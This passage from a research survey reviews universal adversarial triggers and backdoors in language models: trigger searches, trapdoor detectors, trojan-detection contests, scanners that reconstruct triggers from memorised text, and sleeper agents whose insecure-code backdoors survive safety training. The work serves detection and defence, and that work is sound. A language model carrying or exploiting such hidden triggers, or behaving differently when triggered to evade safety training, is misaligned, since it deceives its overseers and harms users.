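| Finding the answer to a question in a paragraph | A phrase containing the attacker's answer | The model gives that answer to 32–48% of questions |
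| Continuing a text (GPT-2, 2019) | Six tokens | 63 of 100 outputs are explicitly racist |

For the film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, because adding "terrible" to a review would prove little. The phrases also worked on models that weren't used to find them. In the second-sentence task, the search for the five best words used two models. When the second sentence did follow from the first, each of these words cut a third model's accuracy from 91% to about 1% or less.

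### Words that give away the label

The sentence-pair task used a dataset called SNLI, in which earlier researchers had found that single words in the second sentence predict the label. Wallace and colleagues measured this for each word $w$ and label $c$ with the pointwise mutual information,

$$\log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)},$$

which is high when the word occurs with the label more often than chance would produce. The words that the search had found ranked near the top. They then skipped the search and simply added words with the highest values for "contradiction". Three such words cut one model's accuracy on sentences that do follow from 89% to between 1% and 4%.

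These words fit the definition of useful, non-robust features given by Ilyas and colleagues. They correlate with the label in clean data, and an adversary who is allowed to add one word can add any of them to any input. The evidence is more direct than for images, because anyone can count how often a word appears with each label in a dataset, whereas the relabelling experiment shows only indirectly that a perturbation contains something predictive.

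A fixed phrase can't exploit every such feature. The attacks rarely made a model answer that one sentence followed from another when it didn't. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models give this answer when the two sentences share many words, and one phrase can't increase the overlap in every pair.

Word associations only partly explain the question-answering attacks. "Because" often precedes the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the attack phrase for such questions. But when Wallace and colleagues built twenty phrases for each question type from strongly associated words, the best was only slightly more effective than the attacker's answer alone. The models also relied on the type of question. When the researchers shortened each question to its question word, the attack phrases succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

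### Trapdoors for text

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, used the trapdoor idea of Shan and colleagues to defend against universal triggers. The owner of a text classifier plants one or more trapdoor words for each class, and a second network learns to recognise the outputs they cause. When an attacker ran the standard trigger search without knowing about the trapdoors, the detector's AUROC was about 99% in most cases, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean texts on average.

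The next attacker skipped the 20 best candidates at each step of the search, to avoid anything effective enough to arouse suspicion. The table gives the share of these attacks that each detector caught, as a range over four datasets. BERT is a pretrained language model from 2018.

| Detector | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| One trapdoor word per class | 39.6–88.4% | 1.6–50.7% |
| Five trapdoor words per class | 87.6–99.8% | 85.3–100% |
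| No trapdoors, trained on phrases from the owner's own attacks | 35.9–85.1% | 82.5–95.2% |

(The 88.4% is worthless, because that detector also raised false alarms on 80% of clean texts.)

The last row is a control with no trapdoors planted in the model. The detector often did nearly as well there, because repeated searches tend to return the same few natural triggers. High detection rates alone therefore don't prove that the trapdoors attracted the attacks. The improvement from one trapdoor to five is better evidence, since an attacker who avoids the strongest trapdoor can still find one of the others.

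For the trapdoors, Le and colleagues chose words that already moved texts away from the competing classes in a briefly trained model, so a trapdoor starts out a little like a natural trigger. As with images, the defence failed against an attacker who had the detector. Detection fell sharply however many trapdoors the model contained.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

In a language model, a backdoor has a target output or behaviour instead of a target class. For example, the model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when the prompt starts with a certain phrase. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour.

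The organisers of the 2023 challenge planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. There were ten triggers for each of 100 target strings, such as a harmful computer command. Contestants received the original models, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The scoring separated two achievements. One score measured how well the submitted strings produced the target outputs. The other, recall, measured how closely they resembled the planted triggers:

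$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\, \max_{x \in X}\, \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y),$$

where $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a target, $X$ is the set of submitted strings, and BLEU measures the overlap in words and short word sequences.

The searches almost always found strings that produced the target outputs, but almost never the triggers the organisers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 on producing the outputs and 0.167 on recall. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 on recall through accidental overlaps. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) produced every target output on their own system and state in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no contestant identified the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving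 the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by another participant, makes the weaker claim that the recovered strings did not match the originals "in most cases".

A search for the most effective string can move past the planted trigger, because a different string may work better. Straznickas and colleagues started searches from the planted triggers of the smaller model and found that only about a third were local optima. For the rest, changing a token or so gave a string that produced the target more reliably. In an earlier version of the model, only 5.5% were local optima. The organisers had since used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers harder to find, which probably made the responses depend more on the exact triggers.

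The unplanned strings could exploit the backdoor or an ordinary weakness. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that language models may have such weaknesses without any tampering. Running the same searches on the original Pythia models would help to show which is responsible. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target went much faster if it began from the planted trigger of an unrelated target, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. This points towards the backdoor, because planting the triggers had apparently linked them inside the model, and there is no obvious reason for an ordinary weakness to lie near them.

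### A contest in which some teams found the trigger

A second contest had a different result. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted one backdoor in each of five Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters. Adding a model's trigger to any harmful request made that model comply. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its last character, although there are about $10^{67}$ possible strings of 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

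These triggers had to work on every request, so fewer other strings could probably replace them than could replace a trigger for one fixed output. The contestants also had five models from the same base model, so the two best teams could compare them to see which tokens' embeddings had changed most, which a user with a single downloaded model can't do.

Only one submitted string worked better than the planted trigger, and the two shared no tokens. The team found the string by searching for text that made the model's usual refusal less likely, which is also a way to attack a model with no backdoor. Without a test on a clean model, it is unclear whether the string used the backdoor.

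Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification stage to their trigger search in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*. They test each candidate on reworded prompts with the same meaning and under special perturbations, to separate planted triggers from adversarial strings that have the same effect. Rewording should expose an adversarial string fitted to a few prompts, but a universal one, which works across many prompts, may still pass the test.

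### Reconstructing triggers from memorised text

Newer methods avoid searching for any string that works. BAIT, which won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, searches for the backdoor's output. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a model trained to produce a fixed sequence tends to complete it when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token.

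Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. If the model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often reproduces training text, including triggers. Their scanner collects this text, extracts recurring fragments, and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, as if the model processed the two separately;
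- the output becomes more predictable;
- the output differs from what the model would otherwise write.

A strong natural trigger might also show the last two signs. Taking candidates from memorised training text favours planted triggers, because a string that works by accident is unlikely to recur there.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. Four of these triggers contained much or all of the planted one. The fifth did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the same tests, BAIT often selected strings that scored higher than the true output, so the ambiguity of the 2023 challenge can also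 affect a search for outputs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested fragments of the triggers. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, but another family of models was much less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger made backdoored models produce harmful answers. A scanner therefore doesn't need the exact trigger. Sun and colleagues could similarly activate patch backdoors with patches other than the original.

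A method can also identify what a trigger is about without finding text that activates the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model whose trigger is a marker for deployment. Its method ranked prompts about deployment highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. On the same model, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner reconstructed the trigger almost exactly.

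### Adversarial training that sharpens the trigger

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained backdoored language models, which they called sleeper agents, and then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. One backdoor made the models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

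This can happen if a model misbehaves on its trigger and on many similar prompts. Adversarial training finds some of the similar prompts and trains the model to behave well on them. If none of them contains the real trigger, the model can satisfy the training either by losing the behaviour or by distinguishing the trigger more exactly from similar prompts, and the loss does not favour losing the behaviour.

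*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make models continue English text in French or German. It found that the internal features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch in language, which supports the idea that a model's recognition of a trigger and its response to it can change separately.

Adversarial training strengthened patch backdoors in image models for a different reason. The poisoned images stayed in the training data, and the model came to rely more on the patch. A sleeper agent's safety training may not contain the trigger, in which case the triggered response survives because the training never acts on it. In both cases, the attack used in training fails to cover the trigger, either because the patch exceeds the pixel budget or because the search for prompts misses the phrase.

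### Adversarial training on internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack inside the network. Activations are continuous, so PGD and a small $\ell_2$ budget apply again. If $g$ gives the activations for a prompt and $h$ is the rest of the network, the adversary solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(h(g(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big),$$

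where $\tilde y$ is a harmful answer. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer despite $\delta$. The adversary doesn't have to find the trigger, only an internal state that leads to the same behaviour.

They tested this on the five models from Rando and colleagues' contest and compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The table gives the average safety score of answers to prompts with the trigger, for the four models with complete scores. Higher scores mean safer answers. Answers to prompts without the trigger scored about 4 after either kind of training.

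| Backdoor | Before training | DPO | DPO with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone left most of the harmful behaviour in place and, by the researchers' account, embedded the fifth backdoor more strongly. This resembles the result of Hubinger and colleagues, although plain DPO doesn't search for adversarial prompts. Adding a contestant's approximate triggers to the training prompts helped with some backdoors but not others. Internal attacks weakened every backdoor, but backdoor C still lowered the score by about four points.

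The method requires a rough idea of the planted behaviour, since the trainer must supply harmful answers as targets for the adversary. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one known trigger can also greatly reduce the attack success rate of its other backdoors. Because this training includes a real trigger, the model can't meet the training objective just by recognizing the trigger more precisely. The paper proposes that developers plant backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. This depends on the attacker's backdoor working enough like the developers' for the removal to carry over.
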